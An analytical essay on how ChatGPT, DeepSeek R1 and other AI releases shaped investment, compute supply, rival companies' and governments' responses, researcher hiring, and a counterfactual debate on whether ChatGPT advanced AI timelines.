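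Revenue has become a much more important source of funding since ChatGPT's release. In 2022 OpenAI still depended almost entirely on investors. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). OpenAI spent $5.8 billion on compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Stanford HAI. Annualised revenue at the end of a year of rapid growth is higher than what the company earned during that year, but OpenAI's revenue had still become large enough to pay for much of its computing.

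Only part of that computing goes towards better models. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went on running existing models for users. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that only about 20 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users had paid subscriptions in April 2025. A popular release may still attract investment before free users bring in revenue, if investors expect them to pay later.

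Anthropic started later but has grown even faster. Stanford HAI puts annualised revenue around the beginning of 2026 at about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. By the end of July, Anthropic's had passed $65 billion, according to Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives a similar figure for OpenAI in September, but the figure comes from unnamed sources and OpenAI did not confirm it. Revenue on this scale makes it harder to attribute later investment to ChatGPT's release, because customers in 2026 are paying for better models and for uses such as programming that the original chatbot handled poorly.

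The four companies planned to increase their capital spending by about $315 billion in 2026, far more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue when the year began. Fear of falling behind might explain the gap, but so might a belief that sales will keep growing. If high returns start to look less likely, a company that was counting on them should cut its spending, while a company that fears its rivals should cut only if they do. The DeepSeek episode comes close to testing this, because developers kept buying chips even though many investors concluded that AI would need fewer of them. But Taboga argues that lower costs led people to use more AI, which would have made continued buying sensible even for a company with no fear of its rivals. The decisions that Google and Microsoft made soon after ChatGPT's release are better evidence of fear.

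### Whether training compute grew faster

The compute used to train the largest models does not seem to have grown faster after 2022, as it might have if ChatGPT had caused a large increase in useful investment. The trend for language models that Cottier used in 2022 amounts to growth of about 6.3-fold a year. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training compute at the leading laboratories was growing about fivefold a year. The comparison is rough, because Cottier's trend is an average and Epoch was describing the leading developers. A proper test would use the same kind of model throughout and fit separate trends to the periods before and after ChatGPT.

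One explanation is that the release mattered little because developers would have found the money anyway. The other is that they needed much more money just to keep training compute growing at the old rate. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computing each year and training compute grows fivefold each year. The cost of a training run then grows by a factor of $5/1.4 \approx 3.6$ each year, so a run that costs $10 million now would be followed three years later by one that costs about $455 million. Investors who were willing to fund the first run may refuse to fund the second without new evidence that the models are worth it.

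New investment can therefore have a large effect even when the growth rate stays the same. If growth would have slowed to threefold a year without the investment, two years of continued fivefold growth would put developers about 11 months ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

Records of decisions made before November 2022 would help separate the two explanations. If developers had already ordered the chips for their 2024 models, or had firm promises of money for them, ChatGPT cannot have made much difference to those models. If they had planned smaller models, or had failed to find investors for larger ones, the release mattered more. Comparing developers would also help, because Google could pay for large training runs from the profits of its other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic relied on outside money. If investment after ChatGPT kept the trend going, it should have made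 more difference to OpenAI and Anthropic than to Google.

Such a comparison would have to allow for the time between raising money and releasing a model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a Microsoft cluster of about 25,000 chips and released it less than four months after ChatGPT. Since Epoch AI estimates that buying chips on that scale takes about half a year, money attracted by ChatGPT cannot have paid for GPT-4's training. Models from 2024 onwards are a better test.

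Some evidence suggests that OpenAI needed new money to maintain the trend, since its revenue was tiny in 2022 and private AI investment fell by 22% that year. The case is weaker for the leading developers as a group, because Google did not depend on venture investors and might have kept up the pace alone.

The size of training runs is also an imperfect measure of investment. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total stock of compute was growing by only 2.2 times a year while the largest training runs were growing fivefold. Part of the difference comes from cheaper computing, since Epoch based the 2.2 on dollars spent. But developers can also make a training run larger by giving it a bigger share of the chips they already have. Epoch expected this to sustain fivefold growth for only another one or two years. During that time, training compute can keep growing at the old rate even if investment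 slows. Training compute can also grow more slowly even if investment doesn't slow, if new chips go mainly to serving customers.

### Investing in stages

Investors rarely pay for a huge increase in computing all at once, because they do not know what it will earn. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI describes investors instead paying for a moderate increase, waiting for the developer to release a product, and using its earnings to decide whether to invest again. A thousandfold increase might take three tenfold steps, so that investors could stop after a disappointing result.

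Investors learned a great deal about demand from ChatGPT, which required little new training. Without it, they might not have learned this until a more expensive model went on sale. A successful release can therefore lead investors to invest again sooner, although it doesn't shorten the time needed to build a factory.

Epoch AI uses "lead time" for the period between planning a new model and releasing it, and estimates how long the main obstacles take to overcome at different levels of spending.

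| Spending on compute | Main obstacle | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

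On these figures, money committed in January 2023 could have brought more chips into use by the middle of that year. A very large data centre would have taken until 2025 or 2026, and a new chip factory until 2027 or 2028. ChatGPT could therefore still be affecting the supply of computing power years after its release. Partly because of these delays, a study that looks only at 2023 would miss most of the effect.

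Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. The delays accumulate because investors have to see the results of one step before they pay for the next. For example, a hypothetical developer that increases its compute tenfold in each of three steps would have a thousand times as much after three years if every step took a year. If the steps took one, two and three years, it would need six years, and its compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year during the last step, compared with tenfold during the first.

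Epoch applied the same reasoning to OpenAI, which it thought had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that grew at a constant 2.2 times a year, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expected this around 2035. The five-year delay depends heavily on the assumption that lead times grow by a year per step, which Epoch did not use consistently. Elsewhere in the same essay, it implied that the increase is eight months and allowed that it could be as little as four.

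Developers can sometimes build much faster than the table indicates. xAI completed its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money. Investors may learn enough from early test results to pay for the next step before a product goes on sale. But Meta's planned Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years, longer than the table gives for a very large data centre.

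The slowdown Epoch expected has not yet appeared in spending. OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew 2.8 times between 2024 and 2025, and the four large technology companies planned 77% more capital spending for 2026. These figures suggest that uncertainty about returns has held investors back less than Epoch expected, but they do not refute its argument, since companies commit money well before the computers start running.

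### When extra money raises prices

More spending on chips does not always buy much more computing. If manufacturers are already selling everything they can make, buyers with more money mainly bid up the price. How much the price rises depends on the elasticity of supply, written $\eta$, which is roughly the percentage by which production grows when the price rises by 1%. If $S$ is total spending and $Q$ is the quantity of computing that buyers get for it, then

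$$Q \propto S^{\eta/(1+\eta)}.$$

If spending doubles and production responds little to price ($\eta = 0.25$), buyers get only 15% more computing and pay 74% more for each unit. If production responds easily ($\eta = 4$), they get 74% more computing at prices 15% higher. These elasticities are illustrative, not measured from the chip market. Supply responds more over time because high prices encourage manufacturers to build factories.

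Supplies of processors, fast memory and electricity have to grow together, because an AI data centre needs all three and a shortage of any one limits it. If memory is scarce, for example, money intended for more AI processors may mostly increase memory manufacturers' profits. If there is not enough power, a developer may have to leave chips it has already bought switched off.

Some of these supplies can grow only slowly, according to Epoch AI's figures. TSMC made one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, while a $300 billion investment could require tens or hundreds of millions. To make more, factories need equipment from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it, and then more time to install it. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

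The richest developers can keep growing during a chip shortage. If OpenAI outbids a university or a smaller company for the same chips, it can train a larger model even though the world has no more computing power than before. New investment may then bring advanced AI forward by concentrating chips among the leading developers. Economy-wide figures on chip production would not show this effect, and spending figures would overstate it because they include the higher prices.

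Developers can attract more customers than their computing capacity can serve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that its revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold annual growth, according to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026). After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, demand for the model exceeded the company's computing capacity, and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers, Taboga reports.

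## How rival companies, governments and researchers respond

A company that sees a rival's impressive AI system may spend more to catch up, decide that it cannot win, or carry on as before. Announcements are a poor guide to which of these has happened, because a new AI programme may just be a new name for work already under way, which does not bring advanced AI forward. A programme may also move money, chips or people from other AI work, which brings advanced AI forward only if they achieve more there. A programme speeds up AI most clearly when it adds resources that would otherwise have gone to something outside AI.

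### When a rival's success spurs a company on

Economists have studied this question mostly through patent races, in which companies compete to finish an invention first. A company just behind the leader has a strong reason to spend more, while one far behind may give up. In *Competition and Innovation*, Howitt, Griffith and colleagues found that competition encouraged companies that were level with each other to innovate and discouraged those that lagged. Across industries, innovation therefore rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

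An AI demonstration can encourage a rival to invest more, because it shows that an approach works, or to give up, because it shows that somebody else is ahead. The rival's choice depends partly on how much second place is worth. Second place is worth nothing in a pure patent race, but it has been worth a great deal in AI. Anthropic, for example, built a business with tens of billions of dollars in revenue after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The value of second place helps explain why so few large developers have dropped out.

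*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2007) separated two ways in which one company's research affects another. Companies that work on similar technology can learn from each other, and companies that sell similar products can take each other's customers. The two groups only partly overlap. IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel all held patents in similar fields, but in the period studied IBM and Apple competed in personal computers while Intel and Motorola competed in chips.

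In their model, a company's profit $\Pi(k_0, k_m)$ depends on its own knowledge $k_0$ and on its rival's knowledge $k_m$. The company responds to more research by the rival with more of its own if

$$\frac{\partial^2 \Pi}{\partial k_0\,\partial k_m} > 0,$$

which means that the rival's progress makes each further bit of the company's own knowledge more profitable. This could happen if customers buy only the best product, so that a company that falls behind gains a lot by catching up. If the rival's progress instead takes away customers for good, a better product earns less than before, and the company cuts its research. Theory alone cannot settle which case is more common.

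Bloom and colleagues tested the model on 715 US companies between 1981 and 2001. They used patents to measure how similar the companies' technologies were, and sales in different industries to measure how similar their products were. On average, companies did more research when their product rivals did, but the researchers described this evidence as weaker than their other results. When rivals' accumulated research was 10% larger, a company's own research spending, relative to its sales, was about 0.8% higher. In a sample of 1,985 companies, with data up to 2015, the increase was about 0.5%. On these estimates, if rivals' accumulated research doubled, a company's research spending relative to its sales would rise by only 4–6%.

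Part of even this small response may not be a reaction to rivals, because a discovery that makes research in a field more promising will lead all the companies in it to spend more. To separate the two effects, *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (2013), the published version of the study, used changes in state and federal tax incentives, which alter rivals' research spending for reasons unrelated to new discoveries. With this method, the estimated response to product rivals in the larger sample stayed at about 0.5% for every 10% increase in their research spending, but became less certain. The response to technologically similar companies was larger, at about 2%. This suggests that companies increase their research more because they learn what is possible than because they fear losing customers.

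These averages come from thousands of ordinary changes in research budgets across many industries, so they are weak evidence about a rare shock such as ChatGPT. But they are a reason to doubt that companies usually match their rivals' research spending dollar for dollar.

### Racing by taking fewer precautions

Companies can also speed up without spending more. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which teams get ahead by skimping on safety. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

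A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't care who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high $\mu$ means skill matters much more than risk-taking.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it also runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

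$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and greater enmity both make a disaster more likely.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by $e$. A team with a narrow lead takes few precautions, because otherwise the second team could overtake it by taking fewer. The table gives the probability of disaster that their formulas imply for $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$.

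| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A demonstration that reveals how close two developers are could make both less careful. But if enmity between teams is low and skill plays a small role, teams can be safer when everyone's capability is public than when each knows only its own.

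The model contains no dates or budgets, so it cannot be used to estimate how much sooner AI arrives. If the score $c - s$ is read as speed, AI arrives sooner because teams shift effort away from safety, without any new money. The most capable team wins in all three cases, so the risks the teams take do not change who comes first.

Later models let developers choose how fast to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the danger that each laboratory creates for others, and the contest for the prize. It also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals see a developer's internal progress only after a delay, when it deploys a system, so they may be reacting to a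 system that the developer has already surpassed.

An experiment supports the idea that being behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This is consistent with the finding that lagging companies innovate less, because cutting corners is an easy way to catch up in a game, while a company that wants to catch up through research has to pay for it. The players also risked far less than a real developer would.

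### Google after ChatGPT

Google responded to ChatGPT mainly by changing what its existing staff worked on. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times, based on an internal memo and an audio recording, that chief executive Sundar Pichai had redirected many groups. Google had also reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI prototypes and products for a conference expected the following May. Trust and Safety teams normally deal with harmful content, so moving their staff could resemble the trade-off in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but some may have been assigned to make the new products safer.

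Google already had a chatbot called LaMDA, but the business risk held the company back. Advertising had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on advertisements. Systems like LaMDA also made false and offensive statements, which could have damaged a well-known brand more than a small laboratory.

ChatGPT made it seem riskier for Google to wait before releasing a chatbot. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. In April, Fortune (2023) described a report that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk.

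Pichai later said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He had an obvious reason to make Google's delay sound short. Even if he was right, launching a product based on an existing model a few months early would not bring the next model forward by as many months.

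In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. The two had been training separate large language models, and the merger let them put their people and computing power into one, Gemini, which they released in December 2023. The merger added no researchers or chips, but it probably put the existing ones to more effective use. Its timing suggests that ChatGPT influenced the decision, although Google could have had reasons to end the duplication anyway.

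The roles reversed three years after ChatGPT, when Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025 after Google released Gemini 3. Goldman reports that he moved resources to improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. He also promised a new reasoning model for the following week. OpenAI must already have trained a model it could release that soon, so Gemini 3 can have affected only its release date and final adjustments. Delaying advertising could slow later progress a little if OpenAI would have spent the revenue on computing.

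### Microsoft and the new laboratories

Microsoft was negotiating its 2023 investment in OpenAI before ChatGPT was released, although the deal looks like a response to it. Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019, when it invested $1 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, that the two companies were in advanced talks about more money. Microsoft announced the new investment on 23 January 2023. ChatGPT may still have made the deal larger or quicker.

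An early look at GPT-4 seems to have convinced Microsoft to build the Bing chatbot, and ChatGPT's popularity probably affected how hard the company pushed the launch. Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, wrote that OpenAI had shown the company its next model in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft later confirmed that Bing was using an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly wanted Google to react, and told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

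Most of Microsoft's money added to what OpenAI would otherwise have had, but it increased total AI funding only if Microsoft would not otherwise have spent it on its own language models.

People also commonly respond to a demonstration by founding new laboratories. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, the year after GPT-3 appeared. In 2023, after ChatGPT, Elon Musk founded xAI, former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek started in China. These dates fit the idea that demonstrations attract founders, but not every project began with ChatGPT. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021.

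Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, found that newcomers could quickly reach the scale of older companies. They estimated that Google's largest announced training run grew about 10 million-fold in 11 years, or roughly fourfold a year, while OpenAI's grew about a million-fold in six years, or roughly tenfold a year. Anthropic was two years old when it released Claude 2, whose training used an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 7 × 10²⁴ for Google's PaLM 2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

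Anthropic's early researchers mostly moved from OpenAI, so their departure did not enlarge the field. The money investors gave them was more likely to be new to the field. A new laboratory also repeats others' work, because it has to build its own training software and run many of the same experiments. Duplicating another laboratory's model does not in itself bring advanced AI forward, but a new laboratory does so if it tries ideas that its founders' old employer would have ignored, or if the old employer speeds up to stay ahead.

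### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by about four months. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem at length before answering, and reported that results improved with more training and more time spent on each problem. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek presented a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days later, and released R1 on 20 January 2025.

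DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, which is too short a time for it to have started from nothing. It had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1 in February 2024, and it had a large base model ready in December. o1 showed that reinforcement learning could produce a much better model, so DeepSeek could concentrate on it with more confidence. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

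R1 was a more informative demonstration to others than o1 had been, because users could read its reasoning, download its weights and study a paper on its training. It was also much cheaper to use. According to Taboga, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $2.19 per million of output, while OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview ($15 and $60). DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, on top of the cost of the base model. Most of these cost figures came from DeepSeek itself, and later analyses questioned them.

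Investors reacted a week later, after people had analysed the model and begun to use it widely. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a global index of semiconductor companies fell 12% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Among the largest buyers of AI chips, Meta's shares rose 1.9% and Amazon's rose 0.2%, but Alphabet's fell 4.2%.

Large technology companies did not cut their spending plans after R1's release. On 24 January, Meta announced capital spending of $60–65 billion for 2025, and it kept that figure when it reported its results five days later. Microsoft kept its plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June. On 4 February, Alphabet announced about $75 billion for 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and two days later Amazon indicated a total of about $100 billion. Companies prepare such budgets over months, so R1 probably did not cause the increases.

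OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive and promised to bring some releases forward. The next one, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, but he had already said in December that it would arrive around the end of January. R1 may have had more influence on companies' willingness to release open-weight models. Taboga notes that US laboratories responded partly by releasing such models, and OpenAI published two in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2. These gave smaller developers something to build on, but they were weaker than OpenAI's best closed models, so they did not advance the frontier.

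R1 therefore seems to have changed what rivals released more than how much they spent. Its effect on research is harder to see. Once DeepSeek had published a working method, many other groups could train reasoning models without discovering it themselves. But OpenAI and Google already had such models, so R1 was useful to them for what it showed about efficiency. US companies responded similarly to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, with quick product releases. Moonshot attracted investors, and within days it was reportedly seeking to list its shares at a valuation of about $30 billion.

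### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments reacted to one another's AI plans long before ChatGPT. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year plan for "fifth generation" computers, which would reason with logical rules and carry out many steps in parallel. Work began in 1982 and cost about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million). Japanese companies had recently overtaken US ones in parts of the memory chip market, so other governments took the plan seriously.

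| Programme | Start | Planned or actual funding |
|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (United States) | 1982 | Paid for by member companies |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey Programme (United Kingdom) | 1983 | £350 million, of which £200 million from the government |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | 1984 | About 1.5 billion European currency units over five years, half from industry |

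The Japanese plan was only one cause of these programmes. Officials at DARPA, the US military research agency, already wanted a larger computing programme, and fear of Japan helped them get money from Congress. European companies and officials had been discussing joint research since around 1980, partly because they worried about IBM. The British programme had the most direct link to the Japanese plan. A British delegation attended the Tokyo conference, and the government then set up the committee whose report led to the Alvey Programme.

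Much of the money was new funding for AI research. In Britain, a government report criticising the field had led to cuts in AI funding in the 1970s, and the Alvey programme reversed some of them. Alvey called its AI research "intelligent knowledge-based systems", partly because the term "AI" had a poor reputation, so some of the work it funded was earlier research resumed under a new name. The programmes also covered chip manufacturing, software and networks, which would have received some public support in any case.

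Governments had reacted to a plan, since Japan had no working fifth generation computer. Japanese researchers built parallel machines, but the project ended in 1992 without a commercial success, and ordinary computers had become much faster in the meantime. Much of the money in all these countries went to rule-based systems, which contributed little to today's AI, but some funded lasting work such as speech recognition and parallel computing. By the late 1980s, DARPA and private companies had cut their funding out of disappointment with AI, reversing part of the early increase.

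Modern demonstrations give governments better evidence than they had in 1982, because a minister can try ChatGPT and an adviser can download R1. Governments are therefore less likely to invest heavily in a dead end, though they still could.

### Recent moves by the United States and China

China's 2017 national AI plan also followed a demonstration by a foreign company. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and China's best player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. The government published its plan that July, with the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Such a plan takes more than two months to prepare, so the Ke Jie match cannot have prompted it, but the Lee Sedol match may have helped its supporters. Local governments then announced large AI funds, some of which probably paid for projects they would have funded anyway.

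The most consequential US measure was the government's decision in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to restrict exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Officials were responding to China's progress and its possible military uses, not to one product. According to Taboga, commentators partly credit R1's efficiency to the engineering these restrictions required of DeepSeek. If they are right, the controls reduced how much computing power Chinese developers could buy but also encouraged them to find algorithms that anyone could later use.

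Three AI initiatives in January 2025 came too soon to be responses to R1, though their timing makes them easy to mistake for responses. China set up a state-backed AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) that month. On 21 January, the day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend up to $500 billion on US data centres over four years. Some of those data centres were already under construction, so part of the $500 billion was for existing projects. Two days after the Stargate announcement, Trump ordered his officials to write an AI action plan.

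Government spending on AI is now small compared with private spending. The Chinese fund equals about 2% of what four US companies spent on capital projects in 2025. In the 1980s, governments were among the main funders of AI research. Today they can do more through decisions that money alone cannot buy, such as permits for power plants and data centres, visas for researchers and rules on chip exports. Granting a permit a year earlier can bring a data centre forward by a year without any public spending.

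Governments can also try to reduce the pressure to race. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its model to the accord. Common rules could reduce the advantage of cutting corners, but only if each company trusts the others to follow them, and a voluntary accord gives companies little reason for that trust.

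### New researchers and moved ones

Companies can hire far more quickly than universities can train people, so most of the people a company hires in the first year or two after a demonstration must already be trained. Some come from neighbouring fields such as physics and software engineering, adding to the number of AI researchers. Others already work in academic AI groups, and moving to a company may give them access to thousands of times as much computing power.

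Conference submissions are a rough measure of the field's growth. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 3,240 papers in 2017, 6,743 in 2019, 10,411 in 2022 and 21,575 in 2025. Submissions grew by about 44% a year from 2017 to 2019, before GPT-3 was released, then by 16% a year from 2019 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Growth picked up after ChatGPT, but it had been faster in the 2010s, when the best-known results were AlphaGo and advances in image recognition.

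ICLR, another leading conference, received even more papers for its 2026 meeting, roughly 19,500, up from about 11,600 a year earlier. Both conferences' figures count papers rather than people, and researchers may each be submitting more papers, resubmitting rejected ones to other conferences, or writing faster with language models. Many of the papers also have little to do with the most advanced systems, and the leading companies publish less of their best work than they used to. The increase since 2022 is good evidence of greater interest in AI but weak evidence of faster progress at the frontier.

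Recent pay offers show how scarce experienced researchers are. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people received offers that large. Meta was building its Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Goldman reports that dozens of leading OpenAI researchers left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, the lab founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Such offers can raise a researcher's pay many times over, but they cannot quickly increase the number of people who have trained a frontier model.

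Some deals moved whole teams. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had raised $1.3 billion the year before, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. In August, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left Google in 2021. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Investors had brought money into AI by funding these start-ups, but the later deals mostly returned people to large companies.

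Researchers who move between companies can still affect timelines. They know which experiments failed, so their new employer does not have to repeat them. Their old employer keeps its software and records but loses some of the people who understand them best. If the move helps a lagging company catch up with a leader that barely slows down, competition becomes closer and total progress may increase. If it breaks up a team in the middle of an important project, progress may slow for some months.

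New students take longer to affect AI progress. Someone who chose to study AI because of ChatGPT in early 2023 and started a five-year doctoral programme that autumn would finish in 2028. Many will start work earlier as engineers or interns, but the full effect on the number of experienced researchers will come well after the effects on product launches and share prices.

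## Whether the same would have happened anyway

A reaction to an AI system counts toward how far the system brought timelines forward only if the reaction would otherwise have come later or not at all. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had already trained GPT-4, Google had a chatbot of its own, and Microsoft was negotiating its next investment. Some version of the boom was therefore likely even without ChatGPT. People who agree on this still disagree about how much later the boom would have started and how much of that delay would have lasted.

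### The gap that GPT-4 would have closed

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed in early 2023 that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. He argued that it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought it was wrong to treat the $10 billion as money that AI would never have received otherwise. He thought the gap between people's impression of language models and the models' actual abilities would have closed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He proposed asking instead how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

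Suppose investors put $10 billion into language models in December 2022 because of ChatGPT, and would otherwise have done so after GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. Developers would have received the money about three and a half months sooner, but by the summer their total funding would have been the same as without ChatGPT. If investors would otherwise not have invested the $10 billion at all, developers would still have received $10 billion more by the end of the year.

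Christiano's argument depends on GPT-4 arriving on time without ChatGPT, which is a fairly safe assumption because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It also depends on GPT-4 reaching the same people, which is less certain. GPT-3 had been available to programmers for more than two years, and Christiano thought most people still did not appreciate how good it was. If OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to programmers, the gap between how good the models were and how good most people thought they were might have lasted longer.

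Even without ChatGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-4 would probably have come out, because an early look at the model seems to have convinced Microsoft to build Bing's. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, inferred from press reports that OpenAI had rushed out features it would otherwise have released with GPT-4. Both points suggest that the public would have discovered language models by spring 2023 anyway, although ChatGPT may have made Microsoft launch sooner.

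Christiano also doubted that a later discovery would have been better. If people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less at first, but they also have more catching up to do when they learn the truth. Investment then rises more abruptly, at a time when more capable models already exist.

### How much one product can explain

Habryka tried to check his $10 billion figure against the size of the industry. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies like Google. He thought this total varied by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. That half would be $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of it. Habryka considered this share reasonable for what he called by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

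Christiano corrected his own objection about overlapping credit by pointing out that variances, not effect sizes, have to add up. By that rule, a $10 billion effect accounts for only 0.6–4% of the variance if the standard deviation due to products is $50–125 billion. Habryka's figure therefore leaves more room for other causes than his percentages suggest.

If each pair of causes had even a weak correlation of 0.1, a standard deviation of $100 billion would allow for about 27 causes of $10 billion each, not the 100 in Christiano's example. ChatGPT could still easily be one of them, but there would be much less room for GPT-3, Google's decisions and Microsoft's investment to have had separate effects of the same size.

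Another participant in the discussion thought Habryka's totals were too high. He calculated that $50 billion of spending at one large technology company would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, when such companies each employed 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. He guessed that all the major companies combined spent about $50 billion. If we add that to the roughly $104 billion of private investment that Stanford HAI counted for 2023, an extra $10 billion would be about 6% of the total.

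Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have increased investment by $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%. He and Habryka still disagreed about how many weeks this would bring timelines forward, partly because Habryka expected more of the money to go directly towards AGI. The variance argument shows that an effect of $10 billion in one year is plausible, but not whether the same money would have arrived the next year, so it cannot settle whether ChatGPT was replaceable.

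### Whether others were building the same thing

Habryka's case against replaceability was that few other laboratories were working on anything similar. He said that, apart from Anthropic, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training. He did not count Anthropic as independent evidence because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) confirms that several members of its founding team had worked on the scaling laws in 2019, and that the same team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI.

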